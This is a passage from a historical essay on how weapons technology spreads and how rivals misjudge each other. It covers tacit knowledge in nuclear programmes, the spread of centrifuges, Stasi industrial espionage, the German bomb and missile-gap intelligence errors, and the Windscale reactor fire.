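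The table compares the two programmes with three others, using approximate dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who count Soviet weapons development from 1945, when Khariton received the stolen design, although Soviet research had begun earlier.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Significant contact with experienced designers | Began by copying an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
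| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

France took about as long as Britain, although the French scientists who had joined the wartime project had worked on producing nuclear material, not on designing weapons. Britain's veterans of that project may still have saved it time, because France had other advantages. France started eight years later, when more information was public, and had a large staff of its own. Its weapons project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and three times as many two years later. The British test had also weakened the belief, held by many people in France, that only a superpower could build a bomb.

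After both cut-offs, people kept the skills they had already learned. This may help explain why China, with its thousands of trained engineers, tested a hydrogen bomb only three years after its first atomic bomb, when the United States had needed seven. But Britain and the Soviet Union were also faster than the United States, and France needed eight years, so training cannot be the whole explanation. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for developing a hydrogen bomb than for developing a first atomic bomb.

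### How much bomb design depends on tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi use these histories to argue that even a detailed design is not enough to build a bomb. A rival can copy explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, diagrams or computer programs, but it has to develop tacit knowledge for itself unless it can work for a long time alongside people who already have it. If they are right, later programmes should not find the work much easier than the first one did, and attempted copies should differ from the original.

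The Soviet programme fits the first prediction fairly well. When Khariton requested 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His staff had to redo the American calculations and experiments, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in an experienced mechanical engineer because its scientists knew too little about production.

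However, the lengths of the programmes are weak evidence. Every country in the table took longer than the United States, but the United States also spent far more than Britain could. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that each country had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so nobody can say how long the design would have taken on its own. The evidence for the second prediction is mixed. The Soviet bomb differed from the American one only in minor ways, and Britain deliberately changed its design to make it safer.

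The early plans for Los Alamos are better evidence, because their planners understood the physics. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had also taken on the purification of plutonium. According to The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Teller not to join because Wigner thought the task would be too easy.

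Still, some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that this explains everything, but they call their conclusion tentative because historians had not studied the question closely.

They also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and had given up. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers. The designers had a reason to stress experience with tests, since the need for it was an argument against a test ban. But the few weapons scientists who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. A more serious limitation is that most of the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, which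 leave less room for error than cruder ones.

The Livermore laboratory is another test of the argument that a weapons programme needs experienced designers. When it opened in 1952, its staff had access to the Los Alamos documents, but relations between the two laboratories were poor and few of the newcomers had designed a bomb. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. However, it had chosen an untried design instead of copying Los Alamos. Foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded in their first tests, even in countries without any experienced designers. This counts against the strongest version of the argument. A capable state can apparently recreate the missing skill, though it may need years and a large organization.

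Pakistan's experience supports this more modest claim. American officials said China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had successfully tested in 1966. According to an account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, Pakistan still took several years to master the design.

### What the spread of centrifuges adds

Pakistan enriched the uranium for its bombs with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In the mid-1970s he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and contacts at the firms that supplied the parts. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

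Khan brought documents, suppliers and his own experience at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The suppliers were especially useful because Pakistan had limited industry and could buy parts that it would otherwise have had to learn to make.

Centrifuge technology had already crossed borders once with a skilled person. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop centrifuges as a captive in the Soviet Union. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in the summer of 1956, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. Wood and colleagues say this led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and the Urenco countries.

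A rival has to trust such people before it can learn from them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that mistrust limited the usefulness of George Koval and Oscar Seborer, two spies in the Manhattan Project who later moved to the Soviet Union. Zippe had an advantage because he could show the Americans a working machine.

Estimates of what foreign experts contributed need the same caution as estimates of what spies contributed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that some analysts think German scientists may have accelerated the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by five to ten years, through centrifuges and other work. Centrifuge work could not have sped up the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. It could more plausibly have sped up later enrichment plants, but that would have affected the size and cost of the arsenal more than the date of the first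 test.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is the strongest challenge to the idea that followers need help. Kemp examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. MIT News reports his finding that current controls would not have stopped past programmes.

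Part of the reason is scale. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people, with a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a centrifuge plant.

Kemp's evidence is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's weaker claim. Centrifuge builders also need practical skill, but a small team can acquire it with few resources by running a machine, seeing it fail and trying again. Bomb designers can't test a complete weapon nearly as often. Tacit knowledge probably protects a lead less when followers can practise with few resources and in secret.

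Kemp's policy conclusion is more contested. He thinks governments rely too much on restricting supplies and should do more to influence why states want weapons. Peter Jenkins agrees that this deserves debate, but notes in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to settle it. A control that fails to stop a programme may still delay it, and delay is what matters to a leader that needs time to test its own technology. A history of countries that tried to build centrifuges may also be a poor guide to those that never tried because they expected to fail.

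### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

Industrial espionage sometimes leaves enough records for statistical comparison, which weapons programmes do not allow. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies, and its database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate the value of the stolen knowledge.

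The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that the Stasi received between 1968 and 1989 from almost 3,000 informants. The two economists used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017, an earlier version of the study). They then compared the flow of information with each sector's *total factor productivity*, a measure of how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

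The basic question was whether East German sectors that received more information then caught up faster with their West German counterparts. In simplified form, the estimate was:

change in the West–East productivity gap over the next three years = *β* × (information received in the previous three years ÷ the sector's output) + other factors

A negative *β* means spying narrowed the gap, and the estimated *β* was negative. The other factors in the estimate included patent applications in both countries, the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between sectors and changes that affected all sectors in the same period.

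The main estimate could be biased if the Stasi concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, or on those about to fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made a second estimate using only changes in the flow of information predicted from informants who were already active in 1970, before later priorities could influence recruitment, and a third using the loss of productive informants. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. The economists also tested whether the Stasi's information predicted how 18 other developed countries performed relative to West Germany, and found no comparable benefit. These checks make a coincidence less likely, although they did not know why individual informants had stopped reporting.

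The 2020 study estimates that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the 2017 version's data, the ratio for industry was about 35 per cent in 1989, so a 13.3 per cent reduction would have brought it to about 30 per cent. The 2017 version implied an effect less than half as large, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

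Most of the stolen information probably made little difference. The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. Items it rated as low-value also seemed to help, while the much more numerous average ones did not, which suggests that the ratings were an imperfect guide. Spying narrowed the gap most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because engineers in those sectors were better able to use what they received.

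Stolen information helped East Germany but also reduced its own research. Sectors that received more of it later applied for fewer patents, while patenting in West Germany did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure here because a company could hardly apply for one on a stolen design, so research may have fallen less than applications did.

Computers and electronics were the Stasi's main target, accounting for about two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector. Even so, West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany in this sector rose from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989. In November 1986 the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for samples and documents to help it make a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered several in 1988, but the technology was still advancing.

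According to Georgia Tech, the historian Kristie Macrakis, who has long worked on the Stasi's databases, argues that this espionage ultimately failed. She says that secrecy conflicted with the openness science needs, and that stealing drew resources away from original research. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success. The two judgements are compatible if spying slowed East Germany's decline without enabling it to lead. In an article that OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson described it as "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

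### Have advanced weapons become harder to copy?

East Germany's trouble with electronics fits a broader argument by Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. In their view, this added complexity has more than offset the easier flow of information through global trade and the internet. Their argument challenges the "advantage of backwardness" that scholars of international relations have often assumed, in which a rising state copies the leader's technology and avoids the cost of inventing it.

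Gilli and Gilli (2019) compare two attempts to match a leading weapon. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whose heavy guns had made older battleships obsolete. In their view, China was still struggling in 2019 to make jet fighters that rivalled American ones, even with access to cyber espionage and a far more connected world economy.

A modern fighter has many subsystems that must work together, and small defects can be fatal. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), published in The Diplomat, points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in an aircraft with one engine. It found China behind in engines, stealth and aerospace software, and it attributes part of the difficulty of copying such weapons to tacit knowledge. A War on the Rocks article by the same writers quotes the former US defence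 secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

A comparison of one battleship with one generation of fighters cannot establish a general trend. Germany before 1914 was also one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China had to build much of its aerospace industry as it went along. Some of the difference may therefore come from the imitators rather than the weapons. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), and the Gillis replied.

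Other assessments give foreign technology a larger role. Testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology through trade and espionage. Tacit knowledge can still matter under this explanation, since the stolen designs became more useful as Chinese factories became more capable. A design that a rival cannot use today may therefore help it several years later.

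An article in China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China produce equipment faster, more cheaply and in larger numbers than the United States, though it also holds that a country can waste the opportunity backwardness offers. The Gillis judge imitation mainly by whether China can match the best American systems, but a rival may not need to match them if it can build slightly inferior weapons in much larger numbers.

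## Racing against rivals who were misjudged

How fast a government decides to build a weapon depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are. During the Second World War, the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided against a comparable effort. Around 1960, the United States feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, although it was ahead. In both cases, it did not learn what its rival was capable of until it had committed itself to much of the work.

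### The feared German bomb

Physicists who had fled Europe had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Germany had discovered fission, Heisenberg had stayed there, and many thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Allies also knew that Germany was collecting heavy water. The New York Review of Books notes that nobody could think of any use for it except a chain reaction.

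Germany gave up the idea of a crash programme in 1942. The army had already decided to hand uranium research to a civilian body when Heisenberg met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a group of officers that June. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Heisenberg expressed doubts about a bomb and the idea lapsed. Klaus Gottstein says Speer offered to support a small reactor project instead.

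*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the German uranium project at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. It concludes that Germany never began a bomb programme. It argues that a uranium bomb was out of reach, though Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had started a determined effort by about mid-1940.

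Historians still argue about why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. Popp and colleagues stress that no German physicist worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Frisch and Peierls had done so in Britain within days. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, thinks the scientists did try in one sense, because they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Jeremy Stone's essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) credits the German scientists with playing down the bomb so that Hitler would not get one. None of these accounts puts Germany close to a weapon.

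The Allies could have learned some of this from published research. During the war German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many of them by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals in Britain for the first few years of the war, saw no sign of a crash programme and was reassured. Soviet scientists came to the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published. German physicists had kept publishing, unlike the American physicists whose silence had led Flerov to infer a secret project in the United States.

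Groves and his staff suspected a trick when German scientists published on subjects that the Americans censored. Jackson and colleagues describe how the staff assumed that the German government wanted to look careless. In March 1944, a German paper on uranium-238 seemed to show that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance. British codebreakers had also found no trace of a German bomb programme, but the Americans gave this little weight because they could not examine the source themselves.

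Joshua Rovner, one of Jackson's co-authors, thinks these errors were reasonable. Missing a real German bomb would have been disastrous, while a false alarm did little harm in a war that the Allies already meant to fight until Germany surrendered. He adds that such errors can do great harm in other cases, as they did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. His argument justifies the search for a German bomb better than it justifies building an American one, which cost about two billion dollars.

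It is hard to say exactly when the Allies knew. A history that Stone quotes says the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 and the Americans by the summer of 1944. A book by Arnold Kramish, the official who believed he had given Ulam a crucial hint, claims that a spy, Paul Rosbaud, told British intelligence about the German decision when it was made. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls this claim thinly documented.

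The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. It entered Strasbourg in November 1944 and found papers and letters that German physicists had left behind. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that these documents showed that, as late as August 1944, the Germans had only recently begun their reactor work and had not separated any useful amount of uranium-235. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that they had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940.

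This news immediately affected the war. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, asked Vannevar Bush whether the Allies should attack sooner, even if that meant heavier casualties, to finish the war before Germany could use a bomb. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another two years if he needed them. Without the Strasbourg papers, the Allies might have attacked sooner and lost more soldiers to stop Germany from using a bomb it did not have.

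Groves still wanted confirmation. In December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to kill him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing alarming and left Heisenberg alone.

### Why the American project went on

In an account that the US Army quotes, Goudsmit later pointed out that the Strasbourg discovery came eight months before the first American test. But by the time of the discovery, the United States had built most of its plants. According to Popp and colleagues, the project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the project had so much momentum that nobody seriously considered stopping. The United States was also still at war with Japan.

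Some officials had other uses for the bomb in mind well before this. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that they apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and admitted that he did not remember the exact words. But *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, from April 1945, gives his account some support. In it, Groves wrote that the bomb should shorten the war and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead.

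The project's purpose changed gradually. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that a project to build a deterrent became one to build a weapon for first use. Alsos also changed early in 1945, when the army enlarged it and used it to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands.

Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb project. He asked himself why others who had joined for the same reason stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the usual story of Rotblat's departure is too simple.

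*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project and delayed nuclear weapons. That is plausible for 1942 or early 1943, when the government had spent little and depended on scientists whose main motive was fear of Hitler. Even then, if the Americans had learned that Germany had decided against a bomb, they would have wondered whether it might change its mind. By late 1944, the same information could have changed the reason for the work but would have been very unlikely to stop it.

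### What Germany knew of the American project

American secrecy worked much better against Germany than against the Soviet Union. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, looked for evidence that German intelligence had discovered the project, but found only fragments. An informant in Switzerland told Heisenberg that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant, which was true. In the summer of 1944 an official asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Heisenberg later gave two versions of his reply, one that such a bomb was impossible and the other that it was quite possible.

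Early in 1945 German intelligence radioed technical questions to an agent in the United States, unaware that the FBI controlled him. It asked where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from neutrons. By then the Americans were running huge graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Whoever wrote the questions seems to have been trying to build a reactor and to have known almost nothing about the American programme.

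Groves had tried to encourage this ignorance. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Robert Norris describes a June 1944 debate about what captured German agents should report home. Groves's security staff wanted them to say that the United States was doing no atomic work. Groves thought Germany would more readily believe in a small academic effort, so the message named people who had nothing to do with the project.

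In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, several refused to believe it. They had assumed their own reactor research was ahead of everyone else's. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the transcripts are an imperfect record because the Allies wrote down only what they thought important and little of the original German survives. Kurt Diebner, who had run a separate research group and might have known more, said very little.

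The two countries therefore made opposite mistakes. The Americans worked faster because they imagined a strong competitor, while German scientists who thought they were ahead had less reason to press for more money. Accurate information would probably have increased the German effort, but the Germans would still have lacked low-boron graphite and enough time.

### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957, more than a year before the United States made a successful full-range flight. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States. This supposed Soviet lead was called the *missile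 gap*.

Americans feared falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and they also feared a strike on their bombers, which stood at a limited number of known bases. The 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, considered three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under the most threatening, the Soviet Union could have crippled most of the bomber bases with its first salvo by about mid-1961. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy blamed the government for the missile gap, and newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

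The intelligence services disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, lists their forecasts from the year before. The revised figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified estimate from September of that year.

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
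|---|---|---|
| 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 | not given here |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 | about 250 |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats a statement by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs". The declassified September text gives 10 to 25 launchers. Four may be closer to what the Soviet Union had, since the low end of the range allowed for only a few launchers at the test site and one other complex. Ellsberg counted about forty American ICBMs, which would be a ten to one advantage over four Soviet missiles, but between four to one and less than two to one over the official range.

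Satellite photographs did much to correct the error. Censors removed the new sources from the September estimate, but Gresham, in a magazine history, credits the Corona reconnaissance satellites along with other intelligence. For the first time, analysts could positively identify places where the Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles. They knew what to look for because launch sites at the test ranges closely resembled those in the field. They thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty.

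The same evidence confirmed the estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. It also showed that these missiles used fixed sites, when analysts had thought they were mobile. The analysts now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better model. Analysts had earlier forecast a build-up that the Soviet Union was capable of but had chosen not to attempt.

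Later intelligence supported the correction. According to the Office of the Historian, American intelligence later estimated that the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers on 1 October 1963. That was within the range forecast in September 1961 for a date a few months earlier, and less than half the Air Force's figure.

### How much of the American build-up followed from the error

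The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the mistaken sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs. The dates only partly support this. The United States made its first ICBM, the Atlas, a top priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet test, and the Soviet Union would have had ICBMs anyway. Fear of a gap more likely affected how many missiles the Americans ordered and how quickly.

Even there, the error explains only part of the build-up. Kennedy accelerated the missile programmes in the spring of 1961, before the intelligence services had agreed on the lower figure. But the United States kept building for years after the error was corrected. Its force grew from a few dozen ICBMs in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967, and the government settled on that final number well after the correction. Pressure from the Air Force and the wish to stay ahead did not depend on a Soviet lead. Planners also had a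 new reason to build because, according to the September estimate, the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963.

American officials then had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev what they knew. According to Weapons and Warfare, they worried that exposing his bluff would provoke a Soviet build-up and reveal how good their intelligence was. The news soon leaked, and in October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority.

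The following year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, although he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. If they are right, the photographs calmed American fears of a surprise attack, but the announcement that followed added to the pressure on Khrushchev to take a dangerous gamble. A rival that has been bluffing may take more risks once it knows the bluff has failed.

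### Soviet beliefs about American biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories founded in the early 1970s.

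The best-known evidence that Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he and his colleagues had dismissed Nixon's announcement as a cover for continued work. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation, saw no sign of a weapons programme and concluded that he had been wrong. He moved to the United States the next year.

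Alibek was in a position to know what his colleagues said, but their belief that the Americans were cheating also excused what they had done. That belief cannot have been the only cause of the Soviet programme, because Soviet work on biological weapons dated from the 1920s. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, give a large role to the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. This also brought money to a field that Stalin's government had badly damaged. The belief in American cheating would have suited both scientists seeking funds and officers defending budgets.

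American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. In 2000 Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. A similar operation, in which an American sergeant passed false information about nerve gas to Soviet intelligence, is better documented. Such deceptions were meant to make the Soviet Union waste money on research that led nowhere. It is much less certain that the biological version influenced the decision to expand, since Soviet officials had other reasons to expand and distrusted American promises anyway.

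Real events also fed Soviet suspicions. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. This was not evidence of a weapons programme, and Biopreparat had already been founded, so the disclosure can only have strengthened an existing belief. Inspections in the early 1970s might have weakened that belief, but the Soviet government would have had to open its own laboratories in return.

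### Foil that both sides kept in storage

In the Second World War, fear of a rival's response delayed a weapon that both sides already had. Strips of metal foil dropped from an aircraft reflect radar most strongly when they are about half as long as the radar's waves:

strip length ≈ wavelength ÷ 2

An important German radar used waves of about 54 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres worked well against it. A cloud of them filled the radar screen with false echoes and hid the bombers.

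Britain called the foil strips Window and could have used them in 1942. Germany had developed the same thing under the name Düppel. British commanders held Window back because German bombers might copy it and Britain's own radar was vulnerable. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, stopped work on Düppel because he feared the British would find out about it. Copying the foil, unlike copying a bomb design, took almost no tacit knowledge, since anyone who picked up a strip from a field could measure it and make more.

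Britain finally used Window, its radar-jamming foil, against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city. German defences recovered within months by changing tactics and introducing radar on other wavelengths. By early 1944 German bombers were dropping foil over England.

Each side had been protecting a technique that the other already knew. If the British had learned about Düppel, they could not have argued that using Window would give Germany the idea, but they would still have had to worry that using it first would invite Germany to do the same. That danger shrank for other reasons, as Germany moved bombers to other fronts and Britain acquired better radar. Accurate intelligence would therefore probably have led Britain to use the foil sooner, but perhaps not by the full year or more that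 it waited.

### Whether these cases are typical

Writers who warn against arms races naturally choose races that turned out to be mistaken. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pairs the German bomb with the missile gap for this reason, although it acknowledges that not every race is a mistake. Governments have underestimated rivals too. Houghton shows that many Americans who had feared the German programme went on to underestimate the Soviet one, and the first Soviet bomb came nearly four years earlier than the CIA had forecast. Western governments had little idea how large the Soviet biological programme was until one of its laboratory directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

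Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a weaker example of a misjudged rival than its reputation suggests. The Soviet launch on 4 October 1957 stunned the American public and press, but not the government's policy and intelligence staff, according to the CIA's *Sputnik* (2017). Ryan and Keeley (2017) report in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that officials knew the Soviet Union would probably put a satellite in orbit by the end of that year. Both accounts come from the CIA, which has an interest in showing that it was not surprised. The launch is better evidence that the public had underestimated Soviet technology. The shock then made it easier to believe in a missile gap, and so to overestimate the Soviet Union.

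Even forecasts of a single weapon could err in both directions. In 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 400 ICBMs by mid-1963, more than three times the number that American intelligence counted that October. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) then predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the United States and would have "some hundreds" of ICBM launchers by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had more than 1,000 by 1970, and a later American estimate put the total at 1,527 in October 1972. The analysts had thought that the Soviet Union would hold back because the Americans would see a build-up and match it, but the build-up went ahead even though satellites made it visible.

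To find out which error is more common, researchers would have to choose cases without knowing how the estimates turned out. They could take every American national estimate of a major Soviet weapon between 1950 and 1990, compare it with Soviet records and note the size and direction of the error. They would include accurate estimates, such as the estimate of medium-range missile numbers in 1961, which few people remember because nothing surprising followed. Closed archives would still leave gaps, and the results might not apply to countries with different intelligence services.

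To show how errors affect the speed of a race, researchers would need both a sample of estimates and a comparison of what each government planned before it received an estimate with what it did afterwards. They would also need to include cases in which a government did not speed up. Jackson and colleagues describe one such case from the 1960s, when President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, limited the growth of the American arsenal despite intelligence predictions that the Soviet Union was moving towards equal numbers.

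## Secrecy, accidents and the sharing of safety knowledge

A government that hides its weapons work from rivals may also hide the dangers of that work from the people who do it. There is good evidence that secrecy was partly to blame for the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Writers have also blamed secrecy for the 1957 reactor accident at Windscale in England and for a 1967 fire that killed three American astronauts, but the evidence in those cases is weak.

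### The Windscale fire

The two Windscale reactors, called piles, made plutonium for the first British bomb. Each was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels and up a chimney more than 400 feet high. On 10 October 1957 staff discovered that fuel in Pile No. 1 was burning. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the deputy manager, Tom Tuohy, looked in from the top and judged that about 120 channels were alight. Carbon dioxide had little effect, so he used water, knowing it might cause an explosion. Radioactive iodine escaped, and the authorities stopped milk distribution from nearby farms.

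The fire began during a procedure to release energy stored in the graphite. Fast neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and the displaced atoms hold energy, much as a bent spring does. The physicist Eugene Wigner predicted the effect in 1942 while working on American reactors, and it is now called *Wigner energy*. Heating the graphite lets the atoms return to their places and give up this energy as heat. The process becomes dangerous when

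heat released per degree of warming > heat needed to warm the graphite by one degree

because the graphite then keeps getting hotter by itself. Graphite that runs hot repairs much of the damage as it goes, but the Windscale piles ran fairly cool and stored a lot of energy.

The British designers knew that neutron damage makes graphite swell and left room for it, but they did not plan for releases of stored energy. In 1952 the graphite in a shut-down pile grew hot unexpectedly. From then on the staff released the energy on purpose, by turning off the main fans and using the nuclear reaction to warm the graphite. By the official inquiry's count, the release of October 1957 was the ninth. The staff had known about the hazard for five years but had poor means of controlling it. The temperature sensors were in the places that were hottest in normal running, but other places became hottest during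 a release. The operators' written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

Sir William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the published record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee concluded that the operators had applied a second burst of nuclear heating too soon and too quickly on 8 October. This probably burst at least one fuel can, and the exposed uranium then reacted with the air and heated further. The committee could not rule out another cause, a lithium-magnesium cartridge of the kind used to make tritium for hydrogen bombs.

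Lorna Arnold, the Atomic Energy Authority's historian, went through the papers three decades later for her book *Windscale 1957*. She found that the exact cause was still unclear and that the government had unfairly blamed the operators, since an accident "had become inevitable" by then.

### Whether American data would have prevented it

*The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) recounts how the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the wartime partnership and Britain designed the piles on its own. American laboratories had worked with graphite reactors since 1942. If the British designers had seen all the American data, they might have run the graphite hotter or installed better instruments.

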